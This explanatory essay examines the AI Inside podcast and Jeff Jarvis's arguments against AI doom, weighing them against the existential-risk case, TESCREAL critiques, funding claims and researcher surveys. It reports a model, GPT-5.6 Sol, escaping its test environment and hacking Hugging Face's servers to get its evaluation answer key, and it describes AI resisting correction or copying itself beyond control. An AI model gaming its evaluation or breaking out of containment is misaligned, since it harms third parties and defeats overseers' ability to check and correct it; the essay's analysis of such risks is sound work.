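# Jason Howell, Jeff Jarvis and the AI Inside podcast on AI doom and existential risk

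## What is AI Inside, and who are the AI "doomers"?

*AI Inside* is a weekly podcast about artificial intelligence. Jason Howell, a technology journalist, and Jeff Jarvis, a media scholar, have hosted it since January 2024, and Howell's company, Yellowgold Studios, publishes it. Most of its airtime goes to the week's AI news, such as new models, lawsuits, chips, gadgets and Google's latest changes to search. The show has also given a good deal of time to critics of the claim that AI could wipe out humanity, including Jarvis himself. People who take the claim seriously are often called "doomers", a name few of them like.

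### From interviews to headlines

Howell and Jarvis launched *AI Inside* with an 88-second trailer on 17 January 2024. They promised to look at how AI is "used, abused, and built into the fabric of our lives", and named newsrooms, art and copyright, disinformation and worker productivity as subjects, but not human extinction. The first full episode, "AI Positive", followed a week later. Its guest was Rich Skrenta of the Common Crawl Foundation, which maintains an archive of the open web that AI developers use as training data. They discussed news publishers who wanted their pages removed from the archive, and a recent US Senate hearing on AI at which Jarvis had testified. The next week's guest was a technology executive from the Norwegian media group Schibsted. The hosts turned to doom in the third episode, "Follow the Funding of AI Doom", on 7 February, when they interviewed Nirit Weiss-Blatt,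 who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*.

In those first weeks of early 2024, an episode was one long interview followed by a few short news items. By 2026, Howell and Jarvis usually worked through a dozen or more stories by themselves, and guests were the exception. Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research had an episode to herself in February 2026, 46 minutes on AI agents that negotiate with other agents. The change affects how much argument about extinction an episode can hold, because listeners now mostly hear the hosts react to headlines instead of a guest making a case at length.

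Episode 129 came out on 28 May 2026. Podstatus, a site that tracks podcasts, listed 133 episodes of Howell and Jarvis's *AI Inside* (2026) on 10 June, slightly ahead of the show's own numbering, probably because such sites also count unnumbered extras, like the 12-minute introduction to a daily edition that appeared in May. The episode list on Podbean, a podcast platform, runs to 19 August 2026, and a weekly schedule would put the total at about 140 by then. Most episodes last a little over an hour.

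It is harder to tell how many people listen. In June 2026 the podcast had 53 ratings on Apple Podcasts, averaging 4.8 out of 5. Ratings are a poor guide to audience size, but 53 in two and a half years does not suggest a mass audience.

The hosts have also changed how they describe the show. In an earlier description, which Podstatus still carried in June 2026, Howell and Jarvis promised to discuss AI while "neither overhyping its potential nor dismissing public concerns about its development". Someone who thinks AI could really cause extinction will count that danger as a public concern, but someone who thinks talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies that build them will count it as hype, and can then dismiss it without breaking the promise.

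By late May 2026 the show's own feed no longer included the pledge of balance. Howell and Jarvis now described a podcast about "the AI changing technology, work, and daily life", with interviews of "the people actually building these systems", and named product leaders from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The past guests they listed included Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientific opponents of doom, and Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". They did not list Weiss-Blatt. This may mean little, because a podcast description is advertising, and the head of product for Google's Gemini is probably a better advertisement than someone who writes a critical newsletter. Still, it is no longer accurate to quote the pledge as the show's current policy.

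### The two hosts

Howell comes from technology broadcasting. In the show's profile on the directory Play Podcasts, he and Jarvis credit him with "decades of tech media experience at TWiT and CNET" and a particular interest in creativity and culture. CNET is a technology news site, and TWiT is a podcast network founded by the broadcaster Leo Laporte. Howell's programmes at TWiT included *All About Android* and *Tech News Weekly*.

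Jarvis, the older of the two, wrote television criticism for *TV Guide* and *People*, created the magazine *Entertainment Weekly*, and ran the online arm of the newspaper and magazine group Advance. He then taught journalism at the City University of New York for most of two decades, and has kept the blog BuzzMachine throughout. Two of his books bear on his view of AI. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) is a history of the age of print and what may follow it. *The Web We Weave* (2024) defends the internet against what its subtitle calls "moguls, misanthropes, and moral panic". A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the harm, often spread by the press, and Jarvis was writing about such alarms over the internet well before AI doom became a news story. Neither host is a computer scientist; they came to AI through the media business, and so they often pick stories about copyright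 and the fate of news sites.

Jarvis also co-hosts a second weekly AI podcast, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines*, with Laporte and the journalist Paris Martineau. This causes some confusion, and both shows release new episodes on Wednesdays. Howell has no part in *Intelligent Machines*, so what Jarvis says to Laporte there is good evidence of Jarvis's views but not of Howell's.

### What counts as evidence

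Evidence of the hosts' views comes from the audio, the show notes (the published description and chapter list of each episode) and what the hosts write elsewhere. The audio is the best evidence of what anyone said, but it is also the slowest to search, at roughly 140 hours by May 2026. The notes are quick to search but much weaker evidence, because they prove that a subject came up and seldom that a host agreed with anything said about it.

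In the notes for the 7 May 2026 episode, Howell and Jarvis mention that LeCun told students to ignore AI doom narratives. The time codes show that the item lasted about two minutes. The notes don't establish whether Jarvis approved, though a reader might guess that he did, and they give no hint of what Howell thought. The show's notes were also not always proofread. Those for episode 129 were published with the placeholder line "Guest: NAME (if any, eliminate if none)" still in place.

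Episode descriptions occasionally give a host's position. In the Podbean notes for the 30 July 2026 episode, Jarvis responds to an OpenAI executive who had warned of "AI communism" from open models, and "finds himself agreeing with Mark Zuckerberg of all people". More usefully, the chapter lists often link to essays in which Jarvis gives his own views on the week's topic at length. There is less written evidence of Howell's views, so conclusions about him have to rely more on the recordings.

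*Intelligent Machines* does have transcripts, but TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 844 transcript* (2025) begins with a warning that the text is AI-generated and "may not be word for word". Martineau's first name is spelled two ways in the opening lines. A transcript like this is fine for finding a passage but risky to quote from.

### The argument that the "doomers" make

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI doom is the outcome in which advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. The argument that AI poses an existential risk starts with how it is trained. Engineers repeatedly adjust a modern AI system towards behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. The system may end up pursuing something they didn't intend, and this may stay hidden while the system is weak or being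 checked. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps that goal and controls more resources. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even without malice or consciousness. People can manage this while they are more capable than the system. If it came to outdo them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, they might fail to correct it, and might not get another chance after the first serious failure.

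The July 2026 episodes included a small example of the early steps. In the notes on Podbean, Howell and Jarvis describe how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found an unknown software flaw, broke out of its test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was trying to get the answer key to its own evaluation. OpenAI wanted a model that could solve the problems, but on that occasion the model pursued the score instead. The incident did not illustrate the later steps, because the two companies found out what had happened and disclosed it, which is roughly what happens when correction still works.

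Because the argument depends on several steps all happening, people who differ moderately on each step can end up far apart on the conclusion. Suppose there are four steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, training leaves it with the wrong goals, nobody fixes this in time, and the system prevails. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 6% for all four, while someone who gives each step 90% arrives at about 66%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out any other route to the same disaster. Sceptics also differ on which step they doubt. Some doubt that such a system is possible, others that a trained system has goals in the sense the argument needs, and others that people would let it happen.

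On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known public expression of the worry, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of three of the leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, did not.

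The statement is good evidence that the concern had spread well beyond a fringe by 2023, but weaker evidence that the concern is correct, because it contains no argument. It also gives no probability, date or remedy, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 2% could sign it alongside someone who thought extinction nearly certain.

### Who is a doomer, and who is not

That range is one reason "doomer" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means someone who thinks AI doom is likely. In practice, it is a mostly dismissive label that critics also apply to anyone who takes the possibility seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, fits the strict sense. Hinton fits it less clearly. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, which is alarming but well short of likely.

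The usual opposite of a doomer is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible and thinks fears of doom are overblown. The investor Marc Andreessen set out a version of that view in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Both camps tend to agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is coming and will transform the world. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task, but there is no agreed test for it, and Jarvis objects to the whole idea of AGI.

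Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources, and some of its donors fund work on AI safety. Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On this view, if humanity could otherwise last for millions of years, extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, so even a small reduction in the risk from AI would be very valuable. But the worry about AI does not depend on longtermism, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough for most people to want to avoid it.

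Some people reject both the doomers' case and accelerationism. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, another guest on *AI Inside*, opposes the race to build AGI and criticises both camps. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the two camps to a shared set of ideologies that they call TESCREAL.

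## Why does Jeff Jarvis reject the arguments for AI doom?

Jarvis disputes an expectation that doomers share with accelerationists, that AGI is coming. He thinks AGI is a muddled idea and that people can always switch a machine off. He also thinks the press has raised similar alarms about earlier media, and that whoever uses a machine is usually to blame for what it produces. These arguments don't depend on one another. Jarvis makes most of them on his blog, BuzzMachine, but much of the reasoning about AGI and switching machines off comes from the *AI Inside* interview with Yann LeCun.

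### AGI as a confused goal

In *Rethinking intelligence* (2026), a BuzzMachine post, Jarvis writes of "artificial general intelligence — AGI, or BS for short". He argues that human intelligence isn't general, since each of us is good at some things and incompetent at others, and that wanting to surpass it in every way is hubris. He also links the pursuit of AGI to the TESCREAL ideologies, but that is an objection to the people pursuing it. He refers readers to a paper by LeCun and three co-authors for the argument itself.

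Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution tuned people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that we mistake those tasks for the full range because we can't perceive what lies outside them. Their best example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. A programmer can now write software that plays far better than Carlsen without much difficulty, so Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

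Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, and so handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Both claims could be true, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while the paper is about what brains learn with the resources they have.

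The paper's other main argument is about resources. If a developer divides a fixed amount of energy evenly among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that attempts everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result implying that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They give AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of what a specialized system can achieve.

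This argument works against a machine that can do anything, but it is much weaker against one that can do many useful things. The theorem covers every possible problem, including countless patternless ones that nobody wants solved. The energy argument depends on the assumption that learning one task is no help with the next, and the paper concedes that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure. Language models seem to benefit from a lot of shared structure. Howell and Jarvis write in the notes for their 28 May 2026 episode that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in important software. Finding them takes skill at both code and security.

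Jarvis could answer with an example from the notes for the podcast's 7 May 2026 episode, where he and Howell mention a researcher who made up a disease that AI systems then treated as real. AI can evidently be very good at finding software flaws and still be easy to fool about medicine.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this pattern "strange intelligence". Such intelligence is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and it does not advance along a single scale from mouse to human to god. Jarvis has a good case if he means that "as good as people at everything" is a poor milestone.

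But the argument for doom requires only a system that outdoes people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, whether or not it reaches that milestone. Such a system would be just as dangerous if it were bad at laundry. The invented disease is more relevant, because a system so easily fooled would probably plan a takeover badly. That is a reason to be calm about the systems that fell for it, but only while they remain this easy to fool.

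Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also at useful tasks that humans can't do. Many doomers would say that describes what they fear. The Carlsen example supports this fear, because if the best human chess player is weak by the standards of an ordinary program, human ability may not be a high bar in other fields.

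### Machines with plugs to pull

In the same BuzzMachine post, Jarvis writes that LeCun believes specialisation will let a system's creators limit what it does, and so limit its power. Jarvis says other developers imagine a "God machine" that they won't be able to contain, whereas LeCun has "the more mature view" that even intelligent machines are "still machines with plugs to pull".

Whatever LeCun believes, the paper makes no safety argument, and its definition fits badly with Jarvis's argument about safety. AlphaFold is easy to contain partly because it can only predict the structure of molecules. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure their ideal system by how fast it learns new skills, and a machine that can quickly learn any useful task lacks the limit that helps make AlphaFold easy to contain. The paper also suggests combining separate specialist systems and engineering how they coordinate.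 That fits Jarvis's argument better, because engineers could inspect or cut the connections between the parts.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained his own idea of control to Howell and Jarvis on 9 April 2025, in episode 63, AI Inside's *Yann LeCun* (2025). A Chinese translation of the conversation, Roger's Note's *Yann LeCun* (2025), preserves the substance but not the English wording. LeCun said that machines need to be controllable and safe, meaning that people set the objective and the machine carries out the task or answers the question, and does nothing else.

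The design depends on a "world model", a part of the system that predicts the results of the system's actions. Given an objective, the system uses this model to test different sequences of actions until it finds one that meets the objective. Engineers have steered rockets and robot arms this way for decades, but they write the equations of motion by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn them, largely from video. Predicting every detail of a video doesn't work, because too many futures are plausible, so his method, called JEPA, predicts a simplified representation that leaves out unpredictable details. The machine would also have to plan in layers. A person going from New York to Paris decides to fly, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to stand up from the chair, without planning every muscle movement in advance. LeCun told the hosts that nobody yet knows how to build this properly.

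So LeCun's promise of control applies to a design that doesn't fully exist. Most systems that people use now are large language models, and he doesn't claim that they are controllable in this sense. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces, he called for systems that are safe by design and contrasted them with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. Jarvis extends LeCun's reassurance to machines in general.

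The design would also not close the gap between what people want and what they manage to specify, which is the hardest part of the problem and where the worry about AI doom begins. A planner that searches for actions to meet its objective will accept any plan that meets the objective as written, including plans its author would have forbidden had they thought of them. Engineers can add more objectives as guardrails, but they have to get those right too.

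When Howell asked whether AGI might be a distant theory that never comes true, LeCun answered that machines would without doubt match people at everything they do, perhaps to some extent within ten years. He told the hosts that nobody should feel threatened by this, since the best thing that can happen to a manager is to hire people smarter than oneself. But a manager also has contracts, courts and the police, and the staff are human beings who mostly want ordinary things. LeCun added that AGI would not arrive on a single day, and Jarvis offered to buy the drinks if it did. LeCun's second argument is better, because a gradual arrival would give people more chances to notice mistakes while they could still fix them.

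Jarvis also takes comfort from LeCun's view that language models are close to their limits. In the interview, LeCun supported this view by noting that the best models scored almost nothing on the latest mathematics olympiad problems, which they hadn't seen in training. That evidence was out of date by July 2025, three months after the interview, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

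Goldfeder and colleagues repeat another of LeCun's arguments, that errors pile up as a language model writes. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if errors are independent and the model can never go back and fix one. A model that runs its own code and reads the error message can often fix its mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, which took many steps.

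The same break-in is relevant to whether people could simply pull the plug. Jarvis could fairly point out that the two companies found out what the model had done, but by then it was already inside Hugging Face's servers. Pulling the plug doesn't help if nobody has noticed the model misbehaving, or if it has copied itself to computers the company doesn't run, and those are the cases that worry the doomers. We can learn little from the break-in about whether a developer could stop a much more capable model that was trying not to be stopped.

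### A long line of moral panics

Jarvis and LeCun also object to the alarm itself. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would wipe out humanity. He advised students to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have a vested interest. Howell and Jarvis covered this advice briefly in May, right after spending more than six minutes on a video explaining JEPA.

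The students' distress is a good reason to be careful when talking to teenagers, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified. The point about vested interests is fair, but it applies to LeCun too. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, and he argued for that alternative at Brown University (2026) a month before the Axios interview.

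In an essay for the German magazine *Stern*, which he also posted on BuzzMachine, Jarvis wrote that journalists were engaged in their "latest moral panic", this time over AI, after earlier ones over films, television, comic books, rock lyrics and video games. He thinks they have a motive to panic because they believe that writing makes them special, but the internet gave everyone else a voice and now a machine can produce credible prose in seconds.

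He backs this up with a 2020 study which found that no age group in the US spent more than an average of a minute a day on fake news, or more than 0.2% of its media time. That is a good reply to people who think disinformation is destroying democracy, but it doesn't address extinction. Jarvis doesn't list extinction among the dangers in his essay, which are that technology will make us stupid, addict us, take our jobs and destroy democracy. Professional jealousy also doesn't explain the warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did as much as anyone to make the technology work.

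If people have repeatedly warned that a new medium would ruin the young, and the young have repeatedly turned out fine, the next such warning deserves less belief. How much less depends on which past warnings one counts. The fear about comic books and rock lyrics was that they would harm their audience. The fear about AI is that a system will act by itself, so engineered viruses or nuclear reactors may be better comparisons, and warnings about dangerous technologies have a much more mixed record than warnings about comics. Also, nobody could look back on a correct warning of extinction, so the absence of one from the historical record is very weak evidence that such warnings are wrong.

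Calling something a moral panic also assumes an answer to the disputed question of how large the harm is. A critic has to know that roughly before judging the alarm to be out of proportion.

Even if 99 out of 100 such alarms are false, the history doesn't rule out that this one is true. Bengio told Wiblin in a podcast interview that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. Jarvis could fairly reply that anyone can attach 1% to any nightmare and demand action. But to show that the real figure is one in a million, he would have to examine the AI systems themselves and explain which step of the argument fails, which he can't do with the history of comic books.

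Jarvis's studies of print could even support more caution about AI. By his account, books took about fifty years after Gutenberg's Bible to acquire title pages and page numbers, and society took far longer to work out what print was for. He told the World Economic Forum that it was "too soon to believe that we know what the Internet is", and too soon to think we can control it. If that is true of the internet, it is hard to be confident that AI will stay under control. Europe was also able to recover from its mistakes with print, whereas doomers claim that the worst mistake with AI would leave no chance to recover.

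### Blaming the printing press

Jarvis also uses the history of the printing press to decide who should be responsible for what AI does. The authorities at first punished printers for what came off their presses, sometimes by beheading them. Later they held booksellers responsible, and eventually authors. In a BuzzMachine post after his Senate testimony in January 2024, Jarvis wrote that holding an AI model liable for everything people do with it would be "like blaming the printing press". He argued that responsibility "generally lies with the user", meaning whoever tells the program to say something bad or uses its output without checking.

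His example in the *Stern* essay is Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents and filed the ones it had made up. Jarvis was in court when the judge criticized the lawyers, and he blames them rather than the technology. But when Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen got bogus citations from Google's chatbot Bard, Jarvis thought Google might share the blame, because it had put Bard next to its search engine and let Cohen believe that the two worked alike.

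This is sensible for a chatbot, which produces text that a person can read before using it. It is less convincing for an agent, which acts by itself. A press prints what the printer sets, but nobody told GPT-5.6 Sol to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI was both the developer and the user in that case, so it is to blame under either rule. But if the same thing had happened while a dentist was using the model to tidy up a customer database, under Jarvis's rule the dentist would be responsible, despite having given no bad instruction and having no way to prevent it. Liability of any kind also comes after the harm. It can make developers more careful about damage they would survive and have to pay for, but it is no use against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

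A related argument is that strict rules on models, especially open ones that anyone can download and run, would leave a few large firms in control of AI. LeCun makes this argument more directly than Jarvis. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he warned of "a very bad future" in which a small number of companies control everyone's "information diet" through proprietary systems. On *AI Inside*, he told Jarvis that the world needs many different AI assistants for the same reason it needs a varied press, and Jarvis said amen. Jarvis was also grateful for Llama, Meta's openly released family of models, because it let universities run and study models they could never have afforded to train.

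The concern about large firms is reasonable. A company with a thousand lawyers can comply with a new rule that would put a company with three out of business. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the strictest rules only above some threshold of computing power or revenue, though they would still have to decide what to do about a very capable model that a large firm gives away. LeCun was working for such a firm, Meta, when he made these arguments, and he told the hosts that openness helped it commercially because it earns its money from advertising, not from selling models.

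Jarvis's support for open models also undercuts his confidence that someone could pull the plug on AI. A company that keeps its models on its own computers can switch them off. Once it publishes a model for download, thousands of people may hold copies, and no one can switch them all off. Jarvis may well be right that the benefits to universities and small firms are worth this risk, and the best open models are still some months behind the leading ones.

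## Do the beliefs and money behind AI safety discredit its warnings?

Two early guests on *AI Inside* criticised the people who warn of AI doom more than the warning itself. Émile P. Torres objected to what those people believe, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt to who pays them. Much of this criticism accurately describes the AI safety world but is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous.

### One utopia, two camps

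Torres was the guest on 3 July 2024. In the notes for AI Inside's *The TESCREAL FAQ (with Émile P. Torres)* (2024), Howell and Jarvis list the main topics: the acronym, its relation to AGI, how doomers differ from accelerationists, and a connection to eugenics. The acronym covers seven overlapping beliefs and movements:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
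- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarianism: people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: much the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: doing the most good with given resources.
- Longtermism: giving great moral weight to the far future.

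The argument comes from a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, in which Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to a moral outlook that grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, while transhumanists want to improve or replace it with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps developers escape accountability.

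On this view, doomers and accelerationists are two factions of one movement. Both hope that superhuman minds will spread through space, but they disagree about whether AGI will bring this about or kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres would rather researchers worked on well-defined tasks for which they can write safety protocols. Their position is close to the case for specialised AI that Jarvis likes, and it is a better safety argument than the one he borrowed from LeCun.

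The history is worth knowing, but it can't show that a belief is false. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but the standard measure of correlation he gave statistics still works. The history is more relevant to values. If someone promises a utopia, it is sensible to ask who would be welcome in it and who would decide.

In the *Asterisk* essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the argument. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both think citizens should elect their leaders.

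Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. It isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan also thinks Torres gives too much weight to philosophers' thought experiments, such as whether a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could justify letting many people die. Philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and Brennan finds little evidence that anyone in these movements has acted on the worst conclusions.

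Neither Torres nor Gebru seems to have answered Brennan directly. The nearest thing to an answer is a note on their paper in which Globaia, an educational group, explains that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of these views, and that the paper is about the ideologies that drive the race to AGI. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it makes the label much less useful for dismissing any particular person, because a researcher who worries about AI may hold few of the other beliefs.

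Torres also sees AI as dangerous. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of Jarvis, who worries about rules that would entrench the largest companies.

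### Why did Sam Altman sign?

Jarvis was recommending Torres's work before Torres came on the show. Larry Magid interviewed Jarvis in ConnectSafely's podcast *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics*, dated 15 March 2024. They probably recorded it in January, since Jarvis mentions testifying to the Senate "the other day" and Magid is still working on an article for February. Magid asked why the head of OpenAI would sign the statement on extinction, if not to discourage competition.

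Jarvis answered with TESCREAL, which he described as a set of "faux philosophies" that motivate people like Altman and Elon Musk. He said longtermists feel a greater obligation to 10^58 possible future people than to those alive today, so present problems look like blips to them. He also attributed the warnings to ego and marketing, since a company that says its tool could destroy mankind is also claiming that the tool is powerful and that the company should be in charge of it. He said the warnings distract from fraud, bias and the treatment of workers in poor countries.

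These explanations don't fit together very well. If Altman really believes the philosophy, he may have signed because he thought the statement was true, but if he was only marketing, his views on the far future hardly matter. He could also have had mixed motives. Weiss-Blatt agrees with Jarvis that the fear is marketing, but one of her own examples suggests otherwise. Her 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, quotes Altman recalling in 2016, when OpenAI had no product to sell, that his friends talked when drunk about how the world would end, and that an AI attack was one of the favourite scenarios.

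Jarvis has good reason to distrust the number 10^58. With that many lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save an expected 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. That would seem to justify almost any sacrifice. But a 5% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is 400 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future. Brennan points out that people worried about AI mostly expect it to become powerful well before 2100, so their real disagreement with Torres is about the facts.

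### Following the money

Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, appeared on the show on 7 February 2024, five months before Torres. In the notes for AI Inside's *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, Howell and Jarvis write that some AI safety organisations use "questionable surveys, messaging, and media influence" to spread fear. They say the funding comes from groups with ties to effective altruism and totals hundreds of millions of dollars.

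That figure is plausible. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) alone has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also describes how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. But not all the money comes from effective altruists. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, started with $10 million from Musk. His foundation also supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget for 2021, according to Weiss-Blatt.

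The other side has money behind it too. Investors have put $1 billion or more into LeCun's company, so if funding discredits a view, it discredits his at least as much.

Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the press is more convincing. In 2023 *Time* published Yudkowsky's call to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike if necessary, and the *New York Times* ran an essay about AI's "godlike powers". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that coverage should reflect how far rationalists and effective altruists have shaped the debate. Knowing this would help readers, much as it helps them to know that an expert on a new drug owns shares in the company that makes it.

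Her definition of a doomer is less helpful. To qualify, a person must meet all her criteria, which include making up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, not bothering with evidence for them, and having seen too much science fiction. Doomers therefore have no evidence by definition, because anyone who offered some would no longer count as one.

### What does the survey of AI researchers show?

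One of the surveys Weiss-Blatt criticised on the show is the best-known attempt to find out what AI researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders, ran it in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) emailed everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered each person $50 and kept the invitation vague about the topic. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

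Each participant got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

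Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

The wording clearly affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet it got the higher median. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk almost a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they saw example odds of other unlikely events. The survey is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but the 5% deserves little weight.

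Several AI researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took a doomer's perspective. Some required participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. That is a fair complaint about the question on the long-run effects of such machines, but the three questions about extinction don't include the assumption. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part, and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

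Grace (2025) replies to several other objections in *FAQ*. Nearly every respondent answered one of the three questions about extinction, which AI Impacts had assigned at random, though some critics thought only a handful had. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people of all, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the question, the median answer would still be 5%. She adds that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size.

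Still, 85% of those contacted didn't answer. Even if all of them think the risk is zero, which is an extreme assumption, the people who put it at 10% or more would be about 6 to 8% of everyone contacted. That would be a small minority of the field, but a remarkable one when the question is about the end of humanity.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates a badly self-selected sample. The audience at a Harvard event about the danger answered a version of the first question before the talks, and the median was around 50%. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague to avoid this problem.

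In a newer survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use. Another 4% named alignment and control. These results need not contradict the older survey, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about fake news, which has already arrived. Grace also criticises a survey, apparently this one, for a response rate of 4%. In October 2025 she wrote that the results of AI Impacts' own 2024 survey were "coming soon".

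Grace is not neutral. In May 2026 she promoted a podcast version of her own case that AI is an existential risk. But she and her colleagues registered their analysis in advance, published their questions and reported the framing effects that critics now use against them. Anyone who suspects bias can check the questions for it, and critics have found some weaknesses in them without needing to know who funded the work.

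### What a motive can and can't show

A speaker's motives affect how far to trust what they say. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance of serious danger, then hears an expert's warning. If the expert would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the listener should move to about 14%. If the expert is paid to warn people and would do so 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the listener should stay at 5%. The listener shouldn't go lower, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety.

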